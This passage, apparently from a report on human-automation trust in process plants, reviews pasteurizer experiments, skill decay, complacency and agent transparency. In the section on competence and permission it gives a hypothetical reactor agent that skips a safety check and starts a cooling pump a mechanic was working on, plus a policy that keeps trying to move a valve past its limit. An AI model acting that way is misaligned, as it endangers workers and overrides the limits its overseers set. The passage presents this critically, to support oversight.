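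### The pasteurization experiments

Much of the early evidence on trust in process control comes from simulated dairy plants. In the experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. A valve then sent properly heated milk to the output tank, underheated milk back to the vat and burnt milk to waste. Jieun Lee rebuilt this plant for a doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), and set the limits for properly heated milk at 70°C and 85°C.

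Muir and Moray's participants, who were six male engineering students according to Jieun Lee, had to pasteurize as much milk as they could. They could type in flow rates for the pump or switch it to automatic, which matched its rate to the flow of milk into the plant.

The faults were in the pump, which could deliver the requested flow, miss it by a constant amount, or miss it unpredictably. Its display could also be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong unpredictably, giving nine combinations. In the rebuilt plant, the constant error was 10%, and the random error had a standard deviation of 2% of the target. After each run, participants rated their trust by marking a 100-millimeter line that ran from "nothing at all" to "extremely high". They answered similar questions about the pump's competence, predictability and dependability, and their faith that it would cope with future conditions.

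In the original experiment, trust was highest when the pump and its display were accurate, lower when errors were constant and lowest when they were unpredictable. Trust also rose from run to run. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use of the automation, and people monitored it less as they trusted it more. Lee and See also conclude from this work and later studies that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. The likely reason is that people can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

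In a 1992 paper, Lee and Moray used a similar plant to study how trust changes over time. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered, both over several trials. When a fault continued, trust fell until people understood the fault and learned to work around it, then partly recovered even though the fault remained. Lee and See suggest that the recovery may have been incomplete because a person who has switched to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would have behaved.

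The time-series analysis describes the effect of a single fault as an exponential decay. If the fault takes $D$ points off a trust rating, then after $t$ trials the remaining loss is

$$D\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where the time constant $\tau$ measures how slowly trust responds. With invented numbers, a fault that costs the reactor agent 20 points, with a time constant of three shifts, would still cost it about 7 points after three shifts and 3 after six. The agent's capability can change much faster than that. If a thermometer starts drifting at two in the morning, trust built up over months will be too high for the rest of the night.

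Trust was only half of the explanation for what people did. The other half was self-confidence, their belief in their own ability to run the plant by hand. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation containing four pasteurizer experiments, modelled the use of three automatic controllers with a time series. In outline, it has this form:

$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + a\,(T_t - S_t) + b + \varepsilon_t$$

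One model predicts the share of a trial that a person spends in automatic control from their trust and self-confidence during that trial and their standing preference. It predicts more automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence and more manual control when self-confidence is higher. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers.

Those percentages reflect more than trust and self-confidence, because the model also includes what the person did in the previous trial and what the person generally prefers. People tend to repeat their choices, so someone who ran the pump by hand in trial 12 will probably do so in trial 13, even if their trust changes. The fit therefore shows that trust and self-confidence help explain reliance, but not that they explain most of it.

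Jieun Lee's replications suggest that the link is loose.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students recruited | 6 men | 12 men | 6 women, 6 men |
| Performance score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Time with pump in automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation of trust with automatic use | High | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Average trust was almost the same in the two replications, about 80 points out of 100 in the first and 79 in the second, but participants in the first left the pump in automatic more than twice as much as those in the second. Three people in the first replication never used automatic, and three used it the whole time.

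The second replication also measured self-confidence, which allows a direct comparison with trust. Ten participants each ran nine versions of the plant, giving 90 cases. People used automatic control 31% of the time when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and 25% when it was lower, a small difference in the predicted direction. In eight cases the two ratings were equal and very high, and the participants involved all said they trusted the pump, but they used automatic control only 18% of the time. Eight cases are limited evidence, but they show that a person can trust a machine and still prefer to do the job themselves.

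Muir and Moray's best-known finding has replicated less well. They reported that trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability, the reverse of the order they expected. In Jieun Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and in the second it was the best at every stage except the end of training. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) also failed to reproduce the faith-first order in two experiments, though one of these probably overlaps with Lee's thesis. All of these studies had very small samples, including the original, which had six participants, so these studies do not establish a fixed order.

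The most worrying result for a plant comes from *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992). Participants switched to manual control when their automatic controls failed, but very few switched to automatic control when a disturbance impaired their manual control. They continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. If refinery operators behave the same way, an agent that could correct a process upset may go unused because the operator is too absorbed in the problem to hand it over. The participants had no colleagues beside them and faced no risk of a real plant fire, so the size of the effect in a real control room is unknown.

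### When a check is worth its cost

None of these experiments determines how much an operator ought to rely on an agent. That depends on what a check costs, what an error costs and how likely an error is. Suppose that checking one of the reactor agent's actions costs \$200 in staff time and delay, and that an uncaught bad action costs \$50,000 in spoiled product. If the check always finds the error, it pays when

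$$p \times 50{,}000 > 200 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.004$$

The operator should check an action only when the probability of an error is above 0.4%. A check that finds only half of the errors is worth half as much, which raises the threshold to 0.8%. The threshold also depends on how much an error would cost. If the worst result of a small valve trim is \$500 of wasted cooling, a \$200 check is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 40% of the time.

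Now suppose the agent errs on 0.1% of routine moves and 2% of unusual ones, and that 95% of its moves are routine. Its average error rate is 0.195%, comfortably below the threshold. An operator who knew only the average would never check anything. For 1,000 actions, of which 50 are unusual, the expected costs are these:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
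| Check nothing | \$0 | \$97,500 | \$97,500 |
| Check everything | \$200,000 | \$0 | \$200,000 |
| Check only unusual moves | \$10,000 | \$47,500 | \$57,500 |

The average error rate describes the agent correctly but is a bad guide to any particular action. It can also lead to unnecessary checks. If a run of upsets raises the share of unusual moves to 20%, the average rises to 0.48%, and an operator relying on it would conclude that everything needs checking, including the routine moves that don't.

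This example puts dollar figures on Lee and See's specificity, and the saving depends on the operator recognizing unusual moves. Some will look ordinary, such as a routine-sized trim made in response to a faulty reading. If the operator spots only half of the unusual moves, the total cost rises to \$77,500, still better than checking nothing. A display that marks conditions rarely seen in the agent's training could therefore be worth a good deal even if it misses many of them.

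The rule's weak point is that $p$, the error rate, is hard to estimate for rare actions. By the formula used earlier for trials, it takes about 750 actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.4%. Routine trims soon reach that number, but upsets that happen once a week would take over 14 years. Operators should therefore check unusual moves without waiting for evidence that the error rate is high, because nobody knows what it is. Their checks may still miss a recommendation that is plausible but wrong.

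### Operators who switch the controller off

Operators can also be too cautious about using automation. Lee and See take their industrial example of disuse from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork in the 1980s, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Zuboff also recorded what operators in process plants had lost when their work was computerized. One, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of its fire, said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

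Advanced process control can also make operators uneasy because, like a trained policy, it may act before anything looks wrong. Suppose a model predictive controller reduces the reactor's feed while the tank is still at 80°C. The operator suspects a fault and turns the controller off. The PID loops take over, and the temperature stays steady.

To the operator, switching off the controller looked like a success. The trend display shows a steady tank but not the steam or yield that the plant is now losing, which will appear as a small number in a monthly report. The operator has learned that switching off is safe, but nothing about the controller itself. Lee and See describe this as a loop in which people don't use what they distrust, and so never see the evidence that might change their minds. A slight difference in initial trust can then lead two equally skilled operators to opposite habits,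 one always running in automatic and the other always in manual.

Operators' understanding of automation seems to matter more to trust in industrial settings than laboratory studies suggest. Balfe studied railway signallers working with automation in real control centers and found that understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies had consistently found reliability and competence to be strongest. The field result is probably the better guide to a refinery, because signallers work with one system for years and are responsible for the trains, while students in a laboratory study use a pump for a few sessions. Operators can gain this understanding from training or from the agent's explanations.

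Another way to break the loop is to keep showing the moves the controller would have made after the operator turns it off, much as ENEOS operators saw recommendations before the agent took over the valves. People can then judge the decisions without relying on them. Telling operators about known defects also helps. In research that Lee and See review, people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, while people who expected perfection tended to abandon the automation at its first mistake. A supplier who presents an agent as flawless therefore makes operators more likely to switch it off when it makes a mistake.

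When automation is unreliable early on, people's trust in it and reliance on it stay lower even after it improves. A plant that deploys an unfinished agent to gain experience may therefore struggle for a long time to persuade people to turn it back on.

Operators who switch a controller off may be right to do so. If deposits have built up in the cooling pipes since engineers made the controller's model, its forecasts will be wrong, and the operators may have noticed this before the engineers. Sometimes operators object because they expect managers to cut the crew once the controller works. A low utilization figure doesn't show whether operators had reasons like these or simply misunderstood the controller. Engineers should find out why operators switched it off before trying to raise the figure.

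### Trust in colleagues and in the institution

The pasteurizer studies examined one person operating one machine. Several researchers now argue that trust in a machine can't be understood without also considering the control room's crew, training system, maintenance department and informal talk.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), which reports observations in two UK operations rooms, supplemented by interviews with controllers. Controllers work in fixed teams called watches, so they come to know each other's habits. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they use shortcuts and leave much unsaid when they agree how an aircraft will pass from one sector to the next. With someone newly qualified, they spell out their intentions and keep to formal procedure. They can work with a stranger because they trust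 the training and testing that qualified that person. Procter and Rouncefield call this institutional trust and treat it as a baseline on which experience of the individual builds.

Controllers treat their software in much the same way. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, draws on discussions with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a warning tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another thought that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and knew where to be careful with the rest. Procter and Rouncefield describe such knowledge as a map with contours, showing where a tool deserves more or less trust. Controllers gain this knowledge partly from their own mistakes and partly from each other's, and different watches use the same tool differently.

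This looks like well-calibrated trust, achieved with imperfect tools, but it seems a plant could lose it without noticing. If one operator now does the work of three, fewer people can warn others that the agent misjudges the reactor whenever the feed tank is nearly empty. A crew could at least record such cases in the shift log, where the next crew and the engineers will find them.

The study is limited as evidence about plants. It covered existing tools that warn and advise, not AI agents that act, and the 2026 paper is a three-page summary that precedes the full findings. Both papers come from a partnership in which the UK air traffic service NATS is helping to develop AI agents for controllers. A controller qualifies for a specific sector, must work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified and sits among colleagues doing the same job, whereas a plant operator on a night shift may be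 the only person who knows the unit. Controllers also learn to distrust a warning by looking at the radar and seeing that the aircraft are well apart. When an agent slowly adjusts a distillation column, the effects may take hours to appear, and other changes in the plant will obscure them.

On trust in AI, Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that giving people more information about a system won't be enough for successful teamwork in the long run, and that designers should study the relationship between person and machine. They want to measure responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Suppose a cooling valve reaches 85% open while the operator is on the phone. The figure is on the screen, but a responsive agent would also detect that the operator hadn't reacted and raise the matter when the operator could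 deal with it.

The idea is sensible but still a proposal. Chiou and Lee's team drew up 15 issues from its own expertise, grouped them into five criteria and began checking them against published research, but it has not yet tested the resulting scale on people. The contrast with older work is also less sharp than it sounds. Lee and See already included reputation, organizational setting and trust in institutions, and what controllers learn from their colleagues is information about performance and process. The air traffic study adds an account of where that information comes from. A company that focuses only on the agent's display will miss the conversations in which crews form their opinions of the agent.

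### Competence and respect for permission

Trust in a colleague depends on more than competence, and the pasteurizer experiments could hardly test the rest. A crew may refuse to leave an excellent pump mechanic alone on the unit because the mechanic opens valves without telling anyone. The sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished the expectation that people are competent from the expectation that they will carry out their duties and put others' interests before their own. Muir included both in her theory of trust in machines.

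Muir and Moray found that competence captured the meaning of trust better than responsibility did. In Jieun Lee's first replication, responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine conditions. Neither result is much help in understanding trust in an agent with real choices, because the questionnaire measured responsibility by how far the pump performed the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system. That is close to measuring competence, and the two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.79. The pump also had only one job, so it could not exceed its authority as an agent could.

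An agent with access to several valves and motors can achieve a good outcome while breaking a safety rule. Suppose a reactor agent may start the spare cooling pump only after someone has confirmed that nobody is working on it. One night, a software error lets it skip this step. It starts the pump, the cooling recovers and the temperature never passes 84°C. The mechanic who had been working on the pump happened to be in the workshop. Judged by the temperature, this was one of the agent's best decisions, and it would improve any reliability figure based on outcomes, but the crew should trust the agent less afterward because it skipped a check meant to protect people.

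ExxonMobil's separate grades for capability and permission apply the same distinction to a company's decision about what to allow. Operators also need it when deciding whether to trust an agent, because they have to judge both whether it will choose well and whether it will stay within its limits. Chiou and Lee come close to this distinction in their criteria, which include a clear division of tasks between person and machine, and initiative from the machine only where the situation calls for it. But they also want the machine to put shared goals, such as a military commander's, ahead of the goals of the person working with it when the two conflict.

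In a plant, that last criterion could do harm. An operator might hold the feed low because a contractor is working near the reactor, a fact that isn't in any database. An agent that prioritized the production target would be serving the shared goal as far as it could tell from its data. The agent should be able to point out the conflict, but the operator's hold has to stand until someone with the authority lifts it.

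Plants can log commands that the control system rejects because the agent lacked authority, and keep this log separate from the record of errors. Engineers can then review the rejected commands one by one instead of averaging them into a success rate. Many will have benign causes. For example, a reinforcement-learning policy may repeatedly try to move a valve past its limit because nobody included the limit in its training. But a single attempt to start a pump that a mechanic has taken apart is enough to justify taking the agent off that pump while engineers find the cause.

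## Situation awareness and manual skill when an agent runs the process

An operator who takes control of a reactor's cooling valve back from an agent has to know what the reactor is doing and how to run it by hand. While the agent does the work, the operator's knowledge of the current state of the process can become outdated within a shift, and manual skill fades over months or years. A plant could therefore have nobody on duty who can do the agent's job, even if it sets sensible limits on the agent and the crew trusts it about the right amount.

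### Knowing what the process is doing

Situation awareness is perceiving what the process is doing, understanding what that means and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley set out these three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump is weakening while an agent holds the tank at 80°C. An operator with only perception sees that the cooling valve is 85% open and opening by another percentage point every two minutes. An operator with comprehension also realizes that a steady temperature and an opening valve probably mean less water is getting through. Projection means working out that the valve will be fully open in 30 minutes, and that the tank will then warm by about a degree a minute and reach the 95°C shutdown limit in another 15 minutes.

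An operator who can do all this has 45 minutes to get the spare pump running, compared with seven minutes for one who first learns of the problem from the alarm at 88°C.

An agent makes comprehension harder because a trained policy may also open the valve before the tank needs it. What the agent's display shows partly determines whether an operator can distinguish this early opening from a failing pump.

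Researchers usually measure situation awareness by asking people to rate their own, or by asking them questions about the process and scoring the answers. The weakness of self-ratings is that people don't know what they have missed. An operator who never looked at the valve position may feel well informed because the temperature stayed on target all night.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. The paper is only five pages long. Its central argument, slightly reconstructed, goes like this:

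1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. Operators keep whatever the designers couldn't automate, which tends to be rare and hard.
3. People handle rare, hard cases well only if they have kept in practice at running the process.
4. The routine work was most of that practice.

If all four are true, operators get worse at the part of the job they still have. Better automation adds to the problem, because operators have to step in less often.

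The first premise is true of some agents, such as the one at Yokkaichi, which took over the valve adjustments that operators used to make around the clock.

Bainbridge assumed that people would still handle abnormal situations, but Honeywell intends its agents to handle them. This helps the operator only if the agent can deal with nearly all of them. If it clears up only the easy upsets, the operator must still handle the worst ones, without the practice that the easy ones provided.

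Bainbridge supported the third premise with studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators got it there smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and the process swung back and forth around the target. So practice matters for controlling a process by hand.

The fourth premise seems only partly true. Operators who adjust two valves every 15 minutes learn how quickly a column responds and what normal looks like, which helps in an upset. They don't learn to diagnose a failing pump. Operators met few serious upsets before automation too, which is one reason plants bought training simulators. An agent that takes over the routine work therefore removes practice at some of the skills an upset requires, but operators never had much practice at the others.

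Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise a new automatic system have skills from running the process by hand, which the next generation of operators won't have. The good record at Yokkaichi is presumably due in part to operators who remember moving the valves themselves, so it is weaker evidence of how a crew hired next year would perform.

### How skill fades

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without doing a task, and that physical skills generally lasted better than mental ones.

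*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even in those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

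If plant operators are similar, a reactor operator who has worked with an agent for two years will still be able to move the cooling valve smoothly but will have trouble working out why it needs moving. Managers could easily miss this, because an operator who takes over on a quiet afternoon and holds the reactor at 80°C for an hour will look competent.

The most relevant work on refresher training comes from Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues in Germany, who use a simulated wastewater plant. In *Counteracting Skill Decay* (2014), Kluge and Frank taught people to start up the plant, gave some of them a refresher about a week later, and tested everyone about a week after that. They compared four kinds of refresher, including another practice run and mental rehearsal of the steps, with no refresher. The refreshers generally helped people keep the skill.

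That is encouraging, but the task was a start-up procedure with steps in a fixed order, and the gap was only weeks. The response to a pump failure has no fixed order until someone has diagnosed the fault, and an operator may go several years without facing a real one. The experiments support giving refreshers, but they don't show how often a refinery should give them.

### Why people stop watching

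In human factors research, complacency means failing to monitor a system properly because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), with 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

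The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it changed. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Whether the constant level was high or low made little difference.

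In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly everything, so they were able to monitor. When they had other work to do, they shifted their attention to it and left the gauges to the automation. A plant that hopes to give each operator more equipment once an agent is running would be adding the same kind of competing work.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki point out that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent, because a person who checks a system as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures. Suppose an operator checks the reactor agent every 30 minutes, which seems more than enough for an agent that errs once a month. If a fault lasts ten minutes and can start at any time, the operator will miss it two times out of three. The operator can't do much better without neglecting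 other work, so the plant needs an alarm on the valve position.

The 1993 experiment probably understates how hard it is to monitor an agent in a plant. Its automation missed at least one malfunction in eight, which is too unreliable for running a reactor. Operators would see even less reason to check a better agent. However, the participants had no process to care about and no colleagues to answer to, so they may have been less motivated to check than plant operators are.

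### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over after automation has been doing the work. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task, with different amounts of help from an expert system (software that applies rules written by specialists). Some worked without it, some received recommendations, some could approve or veto its choices, and some left all decisions to it. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone.

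People who had left the decisions to the expert system understood the situation less well before the system failed and took longer to decide afterward. Their perception of basic facts was not impaired. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who watch someone else decide take in the information but do less with it. The harm was smaller when the system gave an intermediate amount of help.

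This suggests that the reactor operator could read the valve position correctly all night and still not realize that the pump was failing. Displaying the number in larger type wouldn't solve that. But a reactor keeps changing while the operator thinks, whereas choosing a route is a single decision with the facts laid out.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of these ideas with an AI system in process control. The test used an AI decision aid on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant.

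The whole experiment involved 92 people in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms. The second had paper procedures and color-coded alarm priorities, the third had the same priorities with on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI aid as well. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the third group, with 23 people, to the fourth, with 25. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training.

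The aid was not a language-model agent. It combined reinforcement learning with an influence diagram, which is a map of how variables, decisions and costs affect one another. For each possible action $a_i$, the diagram gives an expected utility:

$$EU(a_i) = \sum_j U(a_i, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$$

Here $h_j$ is a possible state of the plant, $P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$ is its probability given the sensor readings $\epsilon$, and $U(a_i, h_j)$ is how good or bad the result of action $a_i$ would be in that state. For the storage tank, the aid looked ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and recommended the action with the highest expected utility, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic meters an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then chose an exact value, say 5.6, which the aid used only if it fell within that range. Participants carried out every action themselves.

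Participants faced three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while reducing pump power. The third was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. As many alarms came in, participants had to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixed the fault.

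| Fault | Measure (average, in seconds) | Without aid | With aid | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | First action | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Tank pressure control | Correct nitrogen setting | 339 | 259 | No |
| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Switch to backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Reactor cooling | First action | 190 | 117 | No |
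| Reactor cooling | Last action before the temperature spiked | 788 | 680 | No |

The aid helped a good deal with the two tank faults but made no clear difference to overall performance with the reactor fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list the measure in the last row as a response time, which implies that lower is better. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the same measure as survival time, or how long the operator kept the reactor under control. By that definition, the aided group did slightly worse, if there was any difference.

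This result illustrates Bainbridge's second premise. The developers could model the tank from its physical equations, but they judged a model of the whole process infeasible, so for the reactor fault they modeled only part of it. The aid was most useful where the problem was easiest to model, and people were left to cope with the flood of alarms.

### Did the aid reduce awareness?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured awareness by self-rating and by questions during each fault. The self-ratings did not differ between the groups, but the aided group scored clearly lower on the questions. The team suggests that people relied too much on the aid, while those who worked through the procedures took longer and understood more.

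However, the two groups were asked different questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people without the aid were asked which alarm needed checking first and why an alarm had gone off. People with the aid were asked what the aid was about, what it suggested and whether the suggestion was clear. The timing also differed. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the aided group heard its questions right after particular actions, while the other groups heard theirs at around minutes 6, 8 and 12.

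After participants had intervened, the team asked them all the same question about what would now change in the system and why. The aided group scored clearly lower on this too, so different wording in the other questions can't explain the whole gap. Different timing still might, since someone who acts early has had less time to see how the plant responds. The researchers also scored the answers themselves and must have known who had the aid. The drop in awareness may well be real, but its size is unknown.

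The team's other papers don't settle the matter, and they partly contradict one another. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report increased awareness in their abstract, but in their results the aided group had lower awareness. They also found that people who acknowledged more of the aid's suggestions scored higher on the awareness questions. If people had relied too much on the aid, its heaviest users should have scored lowest, but two of the three questions were about the suggestions, which gave people who followed them closely an advantage.

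The findings on workload are just as mixed. According to the main paper's abstract, the aid reduced workload, but total scores on the standard workload questionnaire did not differ, and only frustration was clearly lower with the aid. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from 41 participants and found smaller pupils in the aided group, which they interpret as lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no clear difference.

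Both 2025 papers reuse data from the original study's sessions, so they can't confirm its results the way a new experiment could. Two team members also worked for Hugin Expert, whose software the team used to build the influence diagram.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many people who had the aid preferred the on-screen procedures, and some used the aid only when they were running out of time. Several didn't notice a suggestion at first. Others skipped crucial steps while using the aid and failed to solve the problem. So the experiment's comparison of people with and without the aid doesn't isolate the effect of using it.

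### How an agent could raise awareness

Agents could plausibly make operators more aware of the plant. An operator who has to adjust one column every 15 minutes has less attention for everything else. If an agent takes over those adjustments, the operator has time to look at trends, talk to the mechanic and notice that the reactor's cooling valve is creeping open.

Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear crews fit this account, since their awareness rose with more automation. In the formaldehyde plant, people with the aid had fewer alarms in both tank faults, and an operator with fewer alarms has more time to think about the cause. An agent can also help directly with projection, for example by displaying "cooling valve fully open in 30 minutes" so that the operator doesn't have to calculate the time.

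The argument depends on how the freed attention is used. If the company assigns the operator two more columns, no attention is left for the reactor, and the 1993 monitoring experiment suggests that the operator will check the reactor's agent less closely than before. Even without extra work, the operator may think about something else, as some of the airline pilots did. A company that wants the benefit has to keep the time free of other work and give the operator something worthwhile to look for.

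### Ways to keep people able to take over

Scheduled manual running is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was not feasible. Manual running would use little extra energy. If an agent saves 40% of a column's steam, as Yokogawa reported for Yokkaichi, an hour of manual control in each 12-hour shift would still leave a saving of almost 37%.

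Periodically handing an automated task back to people may also help them monitor the automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had participants do an automated task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the automation was turned back on, those participants caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

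An hour of manual control gives operators little practice, though. At the old Yokkaichi pace, they would make about four adjustments, all of them routine. Plants would also, with good reason, schedule the hour for calm periods, so operators would mostly practice the skills that fade most slowly anyway.

Simulator drills let operators practise failures they rarely see on shift. Suppose the reactor's pump fails once in five years and four crews share the shifts. Each operator will face that failure about once in 20 years, but one drill a year would give them 20 attempts in that time. The drills should include faults that the agent masks and faults in the agent itself. Drills take operators off shift, and they cover only the failures that someone thought of. Instructors should therefore vary the causes and teach operators how to narrow down a fault they haven't seen before.

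The plant could also have operators commit to an answer before they see the agent's. When the valve starts to creep open, they might enter the likely cause and the time left before the screen shows the agent's diagnosis. This exercises comprehension and projection on the real process, and the answers would show engineers how much their crews understand. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs which made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective designs least. Operators would probably find the questions irritating, with good reason if a shutdown were seven minutes away. The method is better suited to problems that develop slowly, and to use a few times a week.

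The formaldehyde team similarly recommends that operators work through the normal procedures when they have time and use the aid when they don't. In its study, participants who tried to follow the procedure and the aid together sometimes got confused and thought the two conflicted, and some of them then gave up on the aid. This suggests that operators would do better to finish their own diagnosis first and then compare it with the agent's.

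Finally, engineers can divide the work so that people keep an active part. In the formaldehyde plant, participants with the aid pressed every button themselves and may still have understood less, so the operator needs to make some of the decisions as well as work the controls. On the reactor, the agent could handle the cooling valve while the operator decides on every change of feed, which requires knowing how much cooling is left. This reduces efficiency a little every day, but it is the only one of the four remedies that keeps the operator's picture of this process current at two in the morning. It should also shorten the time the operator needs to take over. Operators still need drills, because deciding on the feed does not teach them what to do when the pump stops.

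## What operators need to understand about the agent

An operator who decides on every feed change still has to judge whether the agent is right to open the cooling valve. The usual proposal is to have the agent explain its actions. Explanations can help, but the experimental evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests, and a plant can also give operators the understanding they need in other ways.

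Transparency is the extent to which the interface shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. An explanation is a single message about why the agent took or proposed a particular action. A mental model is the operator's idea of how the agent behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, an operator might believe that the agent opens the valve early when the feed is warm.

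Operators can have a poor mental model of even a transparent agent. An operator may read clear explanations every night and still wrongly believe that the agent checks the maintenance records. Another may predict the agent well after working with it for six months, even though its display shows almost nothing.

### How much an operator has to see

In some fields, a "transparent" system is one that works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call this "seeing-through" transparency, nearly the opposite of "seeing-into" transparency, and use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how it can go wrong.

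Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to point the nose too steeply upward. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor showed too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that MCAS would never need a pilot's help, left it out of the flight crew manual and gave pilots no way to see it working. In two crashes that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and the pilots fought it. A NASA presentation lists the crashes among cases where automation doesn't act as people expect because their mental model differs from its logic.

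Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that automation should always be visible. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. Whether a plant's automation needs to be visible probably depends on whether anyone has to step in when it goes wrong. A reactor operator may have to take over from the agent, whereas drivers don't take over from stability control in the middle of a skid.

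Operators don't need to understand the agent completely. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish full comprehension of the inner workings from "attainable comprehension", a simplified account that is good enough to justify relying on automation too complex to follow. Only the simplified account is realistic for a trained policy, since even its engineers can't work out the reasons for its actions from its parameters.

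### Three displays for one intervention

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci, et al., 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the best-known scheme for deciding what to show operators. It has three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and goals, Level 2 its reasons, and Level 3 the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is.

Take the weakening cooling pump again. The agent has opened the valve from 40% to 85% and now proposes cutting the feed. Each display adds to the one before:

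| Level | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Holding tank at 80°C. Cooling valve 85% open and still opening. Proposed action: cut feed by 10%. |
| 2 | Valve has opened 45 points in 90 minutes with no change in feed or temperature. Likely cause: weak cooling pump. |
| 3 | Without the cut, valve fully open in about 30 minutes (range 20 to 45). With the cut, about 50 minutes. Main uncertainty: how fast the pump is getting worse. |

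The first display alone shows the operator what the agent proposes to do but gives no basis for judging it. The second provides a diagnosis that the operator can check against the pump's pressure gauge. The third may be the most useful, because it shows that the feed cut gains about 20 minutes but doesn't repair anything. An operator who sees that will send someone to the spare pump.

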